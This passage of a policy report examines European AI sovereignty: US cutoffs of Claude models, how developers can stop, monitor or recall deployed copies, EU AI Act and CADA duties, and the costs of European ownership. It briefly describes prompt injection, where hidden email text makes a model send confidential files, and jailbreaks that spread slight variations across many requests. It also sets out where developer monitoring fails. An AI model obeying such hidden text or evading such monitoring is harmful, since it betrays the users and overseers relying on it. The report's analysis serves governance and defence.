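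A month later, the appeals court in Washington let the department exclude Claude, ruling under a different law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority responded to the point about the missing kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design a version that would not perform some national-security tasks.

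The courts disagreed about the law and about how far to trust Anthropic, but neither found that the company could switch off a deployed copy. A European ministry holding an American model's weights would likewise be safe from a sudden shutdown, but the developer would still decide what the next version did. The ministry could keep the old version and train it further. *Project Greenhouse* warns that this can lead to a "dead end", because someone with only the weights cannot rebuild the model with different training data or a different design.

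### Licences that run out

The software that loads the weights can enforce an expiry date by checking for a digital certificate with an end date, or by requesting permission from a licence server over the network. A developer can also deliver encrypted weights and supply a key that works for a limited time.

These arrangements let a developer withhold renewal of the certificate or key and so stop a copy of the model that it cannot reach. They work only if the customer agrees to install software that depends on renewal, and a customer who wants protection from a foreign cutoff has reason to refuse.

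If the customer does agree to a certificate that needs renewing, the renewal period determines how quickly the model stops when renewal is refused. A one-week certificate would let the developer retire a dangerous model within days, but an export order that forbade renewal would stop a hospital's system just as quickly. A three-year certificate would give the hospital time to find another supplier, but the dangerous model could run for years. The two sides could instead have a European organisation issue the renewals. An American order to the developer would then not stop them, but the developer would have to persuade that organisation to stop renewing a dangerous model's certificate.

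### Monitoring and the 30-day rule

A developer can act against misuse only if it knows about it, and a filter that checks requests one at a time misses some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will get through. The requests form a pattern, even though each may look harmless alone. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen passwords are hard to detect without watching for unusual behaviour.

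Since releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic has stored customers' questions and Claude's answers for 30 days. Some businesses had used its earlier models with no retention, but Anthropic withdrew that option for the new models on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Automated systems search the stored conversations, and a small group of approved employees can read a conversation in some cases, such as when the systems flag it. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic said that the rule carried "real costs" with customers but allowed it to research jailbreaks and limit their effects.

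According to AWS documentation, Fable 5 is unavailable in Amazon's cloud until the customer selects a setting called "provider_data_share". A customer that is not allowed to share its data could therefore be unable to use the model at all.

European sovereignty rules conflict with foreign developers' monitoring of conversations for abuse. SecNumCloud forbids foreign suppliers to have technical access to customers' data, and CADA would impose much the same restriction from level 2. A European operator could still store conversations for 30 days, but Anthropic could not search them. OpenAI's terms already show a milder form of this conflict. The company normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but customers who want their data stored and processed in Europe must adopt one of four special arrangements, two of which exclude the content of conversations from the logs.

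Both companies are developing ways to monitor use while customers keep the data. Anthropic designed its system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. Conversations can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search recent conversations for signs of serious misuse and send warnings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it lets some eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors without retention. The 30-day rule was still the default in November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

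OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company would receive only the type and severity of any suspected misuse. It could use that information to act against the account, but its staff would not see the conversations unless the customer chose to share them.

Local monitoring can achieve much of what the 30-day rule does. It can detect a stolen password or hundreds of variations of one request, and it leaves the developer with less data that an American warrant could obtain. It is weaker against an attacker who spreads a campaign across five companies, because each company sees only a harmless-looking part. It also fails if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer is the one who receives the warning.

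A limited signal to the developer, like OpenAI's, would help in both cases. But the European Commission's draft would ban moving a service's data out of the EU, and read literally, the ban would cover the signal too. A European operator or public authority could instead receive the signals and compare them across customers, if it had staff who knew what to look for.

In a disconnected installation, control depends entirely on the customer's staff. The version of Claude on the Pentagon's systems records a risk score for each prompt, but the software cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores, so they are useful only if someone at the Pentagon reads them.

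Developers can also look for indirect evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that they study abuse of comparable hosted models, examine modified versions that people have published, and share warnings with other companies, but acknowledges that this does not close the gap. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali describes a more ambitious approach he works on at OpenAI, which combines encryption with technology that lets outsiders verify how a system processes data. He lists incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

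### A flaw found on Monday morning

Suppose five European organisations use the same American model to read and answer email. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a researcher tells the developer that text hidden in an incoming email can make the model send confidential files to a stranger. The developer needs two hours to confirm the flaw, a day to write a filter, and two weeks to train and test a corrected model. All the times in this example are assumptions.

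An insurer in Madrid uses the developer's own service. At 11 a.m. the developer turns off the model's access to email for all customers. On Tuesday it adds the filter and turns the access back on. The insurer does not have to do anything and cannot refuse. Its staff answer customers by hand for a day, and they may first learn why from an error message.

If a retailer in Munich uses a model through an American cloud company's German data centre, the developer can ask the cloud company to suspend the model, and the retailer cannot refuse. If the cloud company delayed, the developer would have to rely on its contract with that company.

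A French ministry uses a copy of the model run by a European operator. The operator receives the developer's warning at 11 a.m. and could immediately suspend the model for all its customers, but it decides to wait for the filter, which it tests on Wednesday and installs that evening. The developer cannot overrule that decision, though it could threaten to end the operator's licence. The ministry can stop using the model sooner if the operator passes on the warning. If the ministry wanted to keep the model running against the operator's advice, the outcome would depend on their contract.

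A Polish defence agency runs the model on a system with no outside connection. The developer telephones its contact at the agency, who needs until Tuesday to reach the right officer. The agency could turn the model off within minutes, but keeps it running and installs the filter the following Monday. If the agency refused the filter, the developer could do nothing until a licence expired or a court intervened. The delay does little harm with this flaw because the isolated model cannot send files to a stranger, but isolation would not help if the flaw made the model give officers false information.

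An engineering company in Finland runs delivered weights on its own internet-connected servers. Its position is the most dangerous of the five, because an attacker can reach its copy but the developer cannot. If the company bought the model under a contract, it receives the warning on Monday and can disable the email function itself. If it downloaded a public copy, the developer may not know that the copy exists, and the company has to learn of the problem from the news. If the company refuses to act, the developer can at most sue for breach of a licence.

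Stopping the model does not bring back files that it sent before Monday. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying such irreversible actions in advance and controlling them more strictly, for example by requiring a person to approve every attachment. Finding out whose files the model has already sent also requires records of what it did. The developer can search the last 30 days of stored conversations for the insurer. The engineering company can do the same only if it kept its own logs.

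The outcome also depends on who discovers the flaw. If the Polish agency's engineers found it and kept it secret, the developer would not know to correct it, and the other four organisations would remain exposed.

### Whose control ends

When a European customer moves to sovereign AI, the US government or the developer may lose the power to stop the model, or that power may pass to a European operator. These changes can happen separately, though people often speak of them as one.

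If a Dutch hospital switches from a model hosted by an American developer to one hosted by a French developer, the US government loses its most direct means of stopping the service. The French developer can still suspend the model, correct it for every customer at once and watch for misuse. The switch need not reduce safety unless the French developer does this work less well than the American one.

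Suppose a German manufacturer obtains a model's weights and runs them on machines it rents from Amazon in Frankfurt. The developer can no longer stop the copy, even in an emergency, but the US government could still order Amazon to close the manufacturer's account.

When a European operator runs the model, the operator can stop it, but neither Washington nor the developer can do so directly. If the operator serves fifty ministries, the developer can protect them all with one call, instead of calling fifty separate installations and depending on each to decide to act. For this to work, the operator needs a contact who answers the developer's warnings at any hour, a contract that lets it suspend a dangerous model, and engineers who can judge whether the danger is real.

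A customer who runs a copy on their own machines can also turn it off, but they may have no security team and may depend on the model for their daily work. The people running a stolen copy, however, may want the behaviour that the developer is trying to stop.

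## Does EU law also require developers to be able to correct or withdraw a model?

EU law requires developers to correct, withdraw or recall some AI products, but it does not expressly require them to keep a remote switch for doing so. The duties come mainly from the AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems and models, and the Cyber Resilience Act. These two laws mostly require a result and leave the method open. CADA would block some remote ways of stopping a model, so it can conflict with them when the remote method is the only fast one.

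### Which duties apply, and from when

The AI Act treats models and systems differently. A general-purpose model, such as Claude or Gemini, can do many kinds of task. An AI system is a product built around a model, and it counts as high-risk if, for example, it screens job applicants or helps keep a water supply safe. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most duties on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

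| Duty | Who must act | From |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents and possible corrections (AI Act, Article 55) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model at the Commission's request (Article 93) | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Obey national orders to correct or recall a system (Article 79) | Suppliers and users of the system | 2 August 2026 |
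| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system (Article 20) | The system's provider | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws |
| Suspend use of a high-risk system that presents a risk (Article 26) | The organisation using it | The same two dates |
| Supply security updates (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers of digital products | 11 December 2027 |

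High-risk systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and later copies of the same design are exempt too. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. If a city council installed a copy in 2029 of a system first sold in early 2027, the provider would therefore have no duty under Article 20 until August 2030. The exemption might discourage repairs, since a correction that significantly changed the design would bring the system under the full rules. This is an inference from the text, and a small fix would probably not count as a significant change.

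### What withdrawal and recall mean

Withdrawing a system does not affect copies that customers already have. *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the act defines withdrawal as a measure to prevent a system "in the supply chain" from being made available on the market. A Milan bank that installed a system before the developer withdrew it could keep using it. For a hosted service, withdrawal would probably end existing customers' access as well, because the developer is still supplying the system each time they use it, but no court has decided this.

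Recall applies to copies already delivered and covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. The definitions of recall and withdrawal refer only to AI systems, but Article 93 uses both terms for models without defining them. The Commission would presumably interpret them the same way for models, but it has not said so.

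### Duties for the most capable models

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks from both the development and the use of those models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must also tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, about serious incidents and possible corrections "without undue delay". They can report only what they know about, and the article does not require them to monitor copies on customers' machines.

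Developers can show they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to keep assessing a model after release. If they find its risks are no longer acceptable, they must act, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Mistral's contractual right to withdraw such a model matches this commitment. The code also calls for safeguards that suit how the developer releases a model, but it describes no technique for recalling weights from someone else's server.

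Under *Article 93* in the Commission's edition, the Commission itself may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes these requests as a way to enforce the developer's obligations. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

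Article 93 covers providers of models but not their customers. If an American developer had sold its weights to thirty European companies, the Commission could tell the developer to recall the weights, but it could not use this article to order the companies to stop using them.

The power to restrict a model could therefore matter more than the power to recall it. If the Commission thought a model too dangerous to leave its developer's control, it might allow hosted access but forbid the developer to deliver the weights. This is an inference, and the Commission has announced no such policy. Such a restriction would preserve the developer's ability to stop and correct every copy, but it would deny European ministries the on-premise copies that protect them from an American cutoff.

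### Duties for high-risk systems

*Article 20* in the Commission's edition requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform the organisations using the system, which the act calls deployers.

The provider is often not the company that trained the model. Anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name is a provider, even if no one else uses it. A Dutch ministry that loaded American weights onto its own servers and built a tool for assessing benefit claims would probably be the provider as well as the deployer. The ministry itself would have to correct the tool, and it could do so because it would have access to the only copy.

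The American developer would still have to help, because Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The European Union's amending regulation makes breaches punishable by fines. The exemption for suppliers of free open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the article would require OpenAI to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on its downloadable model, although OpenAI may not know who those companies are.

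*Article 26*, in the Commission's edition, requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system, and to inform both the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A credible warning from the developer gives the deployer such a reason, so the warning has legal force. The act also requires an off switch, controlled by the customer, so that the people overseeing a high-risk system can halt it.

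However, the duty to suspend use may depend on whether the model is being used as instructed. If text hidden in a maintenance report makes a water authority's model give dangerous advice, staff must stop using it, because they are following the instructions. The duty may not apply if an intruder makes the same model write attack code, because the intruder is not following them.

Deployers must also report a serious incident to the provider first and then to the authorities. Mistral's ban on customers reporting incidents themselves would not prevent these reports, because the law requires them. Deployers that control the system's logs must keep them for at least six months, longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic stores conversations.

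### What the authorities can order

National authorities can act against copies of a model that its developer cannot access. *Article 79* in the Commission's edition lets them require corrections, withdrawal or recall when a system presents a risk and violates the act. They can give these orders to any "operator", a term that includes deployers. If the operator does not act adequately, the authority can itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system, according to ai-act-law.eu. Deployers of high-risk systems must cooperate with authorities. For example, a Polish authority could require a hospital in Kraków to switch off an isolated system that its American developer could not access.

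This procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. But until the high-risk duties begin, authorities will have fewer breaches to base an order on.

The AI Office supervises most systems whose model and surrounding product come from the same company. If the company ignores an order to take corrective action, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office has no such authority over independent customers. National authorities still supervise systems that protect critical infrastructure, so a Dutch regulator would deal with the water authority.

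None of these powers covers systems used exclusively for defence or national security, which fall outside the AI Act. No authority could use the act to recall the French armed forces' copies of Mistral's models.

### Security updates

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix security flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Their products must be able to receive security updates, automatically by default where applicable. Users must be able to opt out of automatic updates or postpone them. According to the recitals, the default does not apply where users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, as in many professional networks, and especially where an update could disrupt critical or industrial operations. A manufacturer would therefore probably not be in breach if a European operator inspected each update before installing it on a ministry's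 servers.

Whether the act covers a delivered model depends on what the customer receives. A package that includes the serving program and filters is probably covered, because those programs are software even if the weights are not. An installation with no outside link could also be covered, since an indirect connection to another device is enough. The act generally does not cover a purely hosted model, and it excludes products developed exclusively for defence or national security. These are inferences, and no court has yet applied the act to a delivered model.

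It is also unclear which of a model's flaws count as security flaws. A model that sends confidential files to a stranger after reading a malicious email plainly has one. But a model that explains how to make a weapon when a user words the request cleverly may be dangerous without being insecure in the act's sense, and the act might then not require its developer to give customers an update.

If a high-risk system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, authorities must treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them.

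### Recalling a copy the developer cannot reach

A developer can probably comply with a recall order without being able to switch the copy off. A recall is a measure "aiming to achieve" a result, so a developer could argue that it had carried one out if it warned every customer, demanded that they stop using the model and offered a replacement. No regulator or court has accepted that argument.

EU lawmakers have taken similar limits into account elsewhere. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Providers must have reasonable safeguards and correct misuse that they observe or others report. According to a recital in the amending regulation, corrections must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. The recital also suggests that providers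 "retaining effective control", for instance through a website, might track misuse. It concerns only these bans, but a developer facing a recall order it could not carry out would cite it.

An authority could reply that the developer chose to give up its control, and that Article 20 makes no exception for that choice. This reply would be strongest against a developer that had sold weights without keeping a list of customers or a contractual right to demand deletion. If a developer had both and used them within hours, it would be hard to blame for a customer's refusal to delete the weights.

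### Safety shutdowns under CADA

A remote safety shutdown would probably count as disruption under CADA even if an EU authority had ordered it. Suppose the Dutch regulator told a Californian developer to disable the model that its Dutch subsidiary hosts for the water authority. At level 2, the subsidiary would still have to block the developer's shutdown command, because the exception for measures legitimate under European law covers only sanctions and similar measures.

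The regulator could avoid the problem by ordering the subsidiary to stop the model. The subsidiary would then be obeying a European authority, and no foreign company would have caused the disruption. This reading fits both texts, but no court or regulator has confirmed it.

The European Commission writes in its memorandum on CADA that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty" and that CADA reinforces the AI Act's objectives. This explains why the Commission wanted a second law, but not which duty prevails when the two conflict. Neither regulation would automatically outrank the other, so a court would have to find an interpretation that satisfied both.

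CADA would also require a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee, even at level 1, that no law or practice in its owner's country requires it to report software vulnerabilities to that country's authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. If the United States required developers to report new jailbreaks to the Commerce Department first, their European services might not qualify even for payroll or stock management. That would depend on whether a jailbreak counts as a software vulnerability, which the draft leaves open.

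### Ways to reconcile the duties

Recall by notice has the firmest basis in existing law. Under this approach, the developer finds the flaw and warns the European operator or customer, who then stops the model. From December 2027, the AI Act's Articles 20 and 26 will require the warning and the shutdown for many high-risk systems. For other systems, the parties would have to write these duties into a contract. CADA's audit evidence on refusing foreign requests is an obstacle, but the Commission could remove it by stating that a safety warning is not such a request.

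Current law also gives European authorities a basis for issuing an order, but this route is too slow for an emergency. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a company that the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. An order is more useful against a customer who has ignored a warning.

Existing and proposed rules only partly support local inspection of updates under a deadline. SecNumCloud already requires inspection, and CADA would too. The European Commission also wants auditors to see evidence that providers apply open-source updates "without undue delay", but it sets no similar expectation for a foreign company's proprietary software. Neither scheme specifies a time limit in hours. A workable rule might give an operator two days to test an urgent correction and require it to suspend the model if testing took longer.

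If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers measures to reduce that risk during talks under Article 93, the Commission can also make those measures compulsory. A developer might promise to keep a current list of everyone who holds its weights, warn them all within 24 hours of confirming a serious flaw, and supply a correction that they can install without giving the developer access. These promises would bind only the developer, so its customers' contracts would have to require them to act on the warning.

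## Would European ownership end American control, and what would it cost?

European ownership would stop the US government from shutting down a service through an order to the provider's American parent company, but it would not end American control over the chips, models and updates that European providers buy. The European Commission estimates that moving public bodies' critical applications to new providers would cost €3 billion to €15 billion. Critics of ownership rules worry less about this cost than about losing access to the most capable AI models.

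### The case for ownership rules

An American company has to obey American orders whatever it has promised its customers. Quartz (2026) reports that Virkkunen therefore expects American companies to have difficulty reaching CADA's highest levels while the CLOUD Act is in force. For the same reason, the European Commission worries that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could interrupt a service. If nobody under American law controls the provider, the American government has nobody to instruct. Even Chavez, who thinks ownership rules achieve little, accepts that they are one of the few tools Europe can use without American cooperation.

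European cloud companies asked for strict rules before the Commission published its proposal. According to Network World (2026), the chair of their trade body, CISPE, and 24 chief executives warned Virkkunen in March 2026 that a weak law would let American services appear sovereign when they were not. Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don’t Block Access*, reports that they wanted to reserve public contracts for European providers and exclude companies subject to foreign law. France took a similar position, while the Netherlands and the Nordic and Baltic countries reportedly preferred to reduce specific risks.

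Supporters also argue that a guaranteed share of government spending would allow European companies to invest in better services. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026) notes that public contracts fuelled the early growth of today's largest cloud companies, and that European companies had no similar opportunity. ICLE's *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack*, a brief written after the June cutoff, calls this the strongest argument for CADA's top levels but still rejects it. It argues that Europe mainly lacks advanced chips, grid connections, late-stage capital and leading models, and that reserved contracts supply none of these.

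### What a European owner cannot prevent

Foreign courts can also demand data from European companies. In September 2024 a Canadian court upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to hand over subscriber data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. According to Barczentewicz, the court found that OVHcloud had a "virtual presence" in Canada, and an appeal was still pending in early 2026. An American court could apply similar reasoning to a European company with American customers.

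Washington can also damage a European company it does not control. Chavez gives the example of MBaer, a Swiss bank. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer. The day after the proposal, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. The bank was already in serious trouble at home, so the American proposal was not the only cause of its failure.

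ICLE concludes that ownership helps against only one kind of interruption, in which a foreign parent orders its European subsidiary to stop a service. That understates the value of European ownership, because most European cloud customers use American companies. If a customer moves from an American provider to OVHcloud, the US government can no longer cut it off by giving an order to the provider's parent company. It would have to sanction OVHcloud or the customer, or restrict what OVHcloud can buy.

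ICLE would rely on encryption instead of ownership to protect data. CADA depends on an EU security certificate that exists only in draft. In that draft, only the grade needed for level 4 requires that nobody except the customer know the encryption keys. ICLE would extend that requirement to levels 2 and 3, for both European and American providers.

This would protect stored files, whoever owned the provider, but not text that a model is processing. ICLE notes that American companies largely control the hardware that can shield data during processing, and that someone with physical access to the machine can sometimes defeat that protection.

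### Dependence on American chips and models

Chavez argues that European ownership may not remove the American power to interrupt a service, because that power comes from the American inputs the service depends on. A European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and models, and need American updates and support. Chavez warns that Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return.

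However, these inputs fail at different speeds. Hosted access to a model can end at once, while weights already delivered keep working but stop receiving updates. A ban on new processors takes longest to have an effect, since existing machines keep running until they break or demand outgrows them. European ownership can therefore give customers months or years to find an alternative, but only if the provider has the weights and enough machines.

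Europe cannot replace imported AI chips soon. The European Commission estimates that each gigawatt of new data-centre capacity needs €3 billion to €4 billion of computing hardware. On that basis, Europe would import €47 billion to €83 billion of chips and servers between 2025 and 2030. Companies outside the EU design and make the most advanced AI chips, so the Commission's plan to triple data-centre capacity would at first make Europe more dependent on foreign suppliers.

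More money would not quickly solve the problem. Barczentewicz wrote in May that buyers had effectively taken all the 2026 and 2027 capacity for the most advanced chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and that new factory space takes years to build. Chips Act 2.0, a companion law to CADA, would support an advanced factory in Europe, but ICLE expects the factory to reach only pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

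Europe has some leverage through ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. But the machines' light sources come from San Diego, and American export rules already apply to ASML's sales. ICLE would prefer that Europe build so many data centres that American AI companies came to depend on them. That might deter Washington from cutting off the whole continent, but it would do little to protect an individual judge under sanctions. It would also be slow, because connecting a data centre to the grid can take three to ten years.

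### Rules that would bind Washington

Chavez, who has held public policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, concludes that only the US government can limit its own powers. He proposes rules for allies and trusted partners that keep security commitments in return. The rules would protect hospitals, core public services and critical infrastructure, and would limit cutoffs in four ways:

- **Grounds:** the government could cut off a partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, a serious security breach or stealing model weights.
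- **Notice:** the partner would normally get a warning, a chance to fix the problem and a statement of the legal power in use. A faster procedure would cover narrowly defined emergencies.
- **Narrowness:** if the concern was a model rather than a customer, the government would have to choose the narrowest effective restriction and justify its breadth.
- **Continuity:** a full cutoff would come only after milder steps, such as slowing the service, and AI that essential public services rely on would keep running even then.

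Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to explain why every foreigner should lose access to Fable 5, and a French hospital that relied on it would have kept its access. But officials believed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, so they would probably have used the emergency procedure. The continuity rule could also be dangerous when the model itself is unsafe. If hidden text could make a hospital's model give harmful advice, the hospital would need the model stopped, and Chavez does not explain how his rule would allow for that.

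A later president could revoke the rules, as Chavez acknowledges, noting that Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Chavez would begin by writing the limits into deals under the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to sales of American AI abroad. A president could still break such a promise but would suffer politically, as he would for abandoning the "ironclad" assurance of chip supplies that officials gave the United Arab Emirates. Chavez would later have Congress put the rules into law, which is much harder to undo.

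Neither step would give Europe certainty, because Congress can amend its own laws and the officials who use an emergency exception decide how narrowly to apply it.

GPS offers a stronger precedent. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. A president can cancel a promise overnight but cannot quickly add a missing feature to satellites in orbit. The closest equivalent for AI would be to give European customers the model weights. That would protect them from a sudden American cutoff, but it would also leave the developer unable to stop a dangerous copy. Chavez also points out that Europe was already building its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, and that the GPS commitment did not persuade it to stop.

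Chavez thinks binding assurances would give the Commission grounds to admit American providers to CADA's higher levels. He argues that if it still refused, the levels would be industrial policy rather than a measure of sovereignty. The Commission could reasonably reply that CADA's test is whether a country has laws that can force a provider to interrupt its service, and that these laws would remain in force even if the country promised to use them sparingly.

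ICLE suggests changing that test so that CADA excludes providers controlled by adversaries but admits those from allies. It argues that a Western company ordered to act against an ally may resist, go to court and delay. The June order weakens this argument, because Anthropic disabled both models within hours. The order better fits ICLE's other claim that pressure from an ally is easier to see and reverse.

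### The risk of a general cutoff after June 2026

In August 2025 Rudolph thought a general cutoff was possible but unlikely, because of the harm it would do to the United States. He suggested that trade negotiators exchange assurances. The United States would declare that it was not considering a kill switch, and Europe would keep its market open to American companies that followed its rules. Europe could also threaten to retaliate through its Anti-Coercion Instrument, created in 2023, which allows the EU to ban services or exclude companies from public contracts.

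Rudolph's estimate is consistent with the events of June, when the government restricted two new models for 18 days while older models and ordinary cloud services kept working. However, Rudolph's reasoning is about a president who weighs the consequences of deliberately hurting Europe. In June, officials were reacting to a report about a jailbreak, and Europeans lost access along with everyone else. A deliberate cutoff of all Europe may therefore still be a remote possibility, but losing a particular model is clearly more likely than the estimate might suggest.

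### What Europe might lose

Barczentewicz fears that excluding American providers would hurt European users more than it would hurt the providers. He works for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which receives money from companies with interests on both sides of the debate. His brief cites the consultancy SemiAnalysis's ratings of companies that rent out AI computing clusters. In April 2026 the top three tiers included only three EU companies: Scaleway, GCORE and Nebius, which split from the Russian company Yandex in 2024.

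The cost depends on whether the customer is training a model or running one. In SemiAnalysis's model, training a large language model on a third-tier cluster costs about 15% more than on a second-tier one, even if the hourly price is the same. When a company runs a finished model, the difference is less than 1% in the scenario SemiAnalysis examined. Barczentewicz accepts that European clouds are good enough for many smaller models.

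He worries more about companies losing access to Claude, GPT or Gemini. SemiAnalysis estimates that the productivity gains from such models can be worth five to ten times what customers pay. It also estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue, about $9 billion in late 2025, had passed $44 billion by the following spring, so customers evidently value the best models highly.

Leading American models are more capable than European ones, but these sources do not show by how much. ICLE places OpenAI and Anthropic first, with Google close behind, and describes Europe's best models as useful but "not in the same class". Neither ICLE brief compares the American and European models on a common test. The gap probably varies by task, since several less capable models found the same software flaws that led to Fable 5's withdrawal.

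European providers could use foreign models whose weights are published. Barczentewicz notes that many of the strongest such models are Chinese. A provider in Lyon could run one on its own machines, and neither the American nor the Chinese government could switch it off, though the provider would have to check the model for hidden flaws and correct them itself.

CADA is narrower than the general exclusion Barczentewicz feared. As William Fry points out, most public demand falls in the two lower levels, which would stay open to large American companies, and the act allows exceptions at the higher levels. ICLE welcomes these limits but doubts they will last. The Commission could overrule a government that chose too low a level, and European cloud companies would have a commercial interest in pushing more work into the higher levels.

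The consultancy McKinsey estimates, in figures cited by the European Commission, that Europe could gain up to €480 billion a year by 2030 if it adopted AI widely and its own companies captured most of the value. With equally wide adoption but continued dependence on foreign companies, it would gain about €375 billion, and with low adoption only €80 billion to €100 billion. On these figures, ownership is worth pursuing if it does not slow adoption much, but Europe would lose heavily if sovereignty rules kept organisations from using AI.

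### The case that CADA is too weak

In a November 2026 report for Open Future, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argued that CADA does too little to reduce dependence on American companies. Many public uses would fall under level 1, where authorities would not assess them against CADA's full risk criteria. Level 2 would allow "sovereign" services involving American companies, and level 3 makes an exception for recognised countries. Warso and Irion also warned that the levels could stop authorities from asking for more protection than CADA prescribes.

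They would include chips and other hardware in the assessment and make using several suppliers the default. They would also give independent national regulators the coordinating role that CADA gives the Commission, because they consider the Commission exposed to geopolitical pressure. For example, the United States might demand recognition under CADA as part of a trade deal. Warso and Irion want the Commission to consult the public before recognising any country and to publish its reasons.

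They also propose preferring open-source software. If authorities applied the same preference to AI models, more authorities would hold the weights themselves. That would protect them better from a cutoff but also leave more copies that a developer could not stop or correct.

The European Commission replies that a general "Buy European" rule would not suit public purchasing because Europe still relies heavily on foreign providers. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supports the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) in its position paper *Cloud AI Development Act*, but wants it to remain open to trusted partners. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposes the act altogether. Its statement, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), calls the act discriminatory and says it risks fragmenting the market. The Commission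 has a fair reply on fragmentation, since national schemes already differ and CADA would let one audit count throughout the EU.

The Commission's own figures support Warso and Irion. It expects the EU's public cloud market to reach about €320 billion in 2030, with the public sector accounting for 14%. If a tenth of public-sector spending needed level 3 or 4, the market reserved for providers under European control would be worth €4.48 billion, or 1.4% of the total. The Commission wants European providers to double their market share to 30% by 2035, so most of the growth would have to come from customers that CADA does not require to choose them.

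### The cost of moving

The €3 billion to €15 billion estimate covers a limited set of critical applications at about 6,400 public bodies. The European Commission expects the work to take three years from 2030. It estimates that moving a small application would cost €20,000 to €50,000 and moving a large one would cost €500,000. A town with 200 computer systems might move 60 of them for about €5 million to €6 million over five years.

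The Commission says that no measure obliges an authority to move an existing service. This is hard to reconcile with the act's 12-month limit for bodies that must change provider after a risk assessment.

Sovereign services may also cost more. The consultancy BCG found that American companies charged 10% to 30% more for them than for their ordinary clouds. In competitive tenders that the Commission saw in confidence, prices ranged from 12% higher to 10% lower. European providers told the Commission that sovereignty requirements should not raise their prices.

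The Commission expects the cloud measures to cost authorities €4 billion to €18 billion over ten years and save them €21 billion to €61 billion. These savings are weak evidence for ownership rules, because much of them would come from joint purchasing, and governments could also negotiate jointly with American companies. The Commission assumes that joint purchasing will grow from 2% to 20% of authorities' spending on cloud and AI services and bring discounts of up to 40%.

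The Commission's detailed examples are websites and databases. An authority that changes its AI model would also have to rewrite its instructions and test whether the new model's answers were good enough. The estimates do not include a separate figure for this work.

### Whether European buyers have switched

Some organisations have switched providers or started to. The International Criminal Court is replacing Microsoft Office, and the European Commission has bought cloud services from European providers. The Commission also describes a public document service with more than 100 million visits a year that moved from a large commercial cloud to a sovereign one. The move took about 8,000 hours of work, partly because engineers replaced proprietary software with open-source alternatives.

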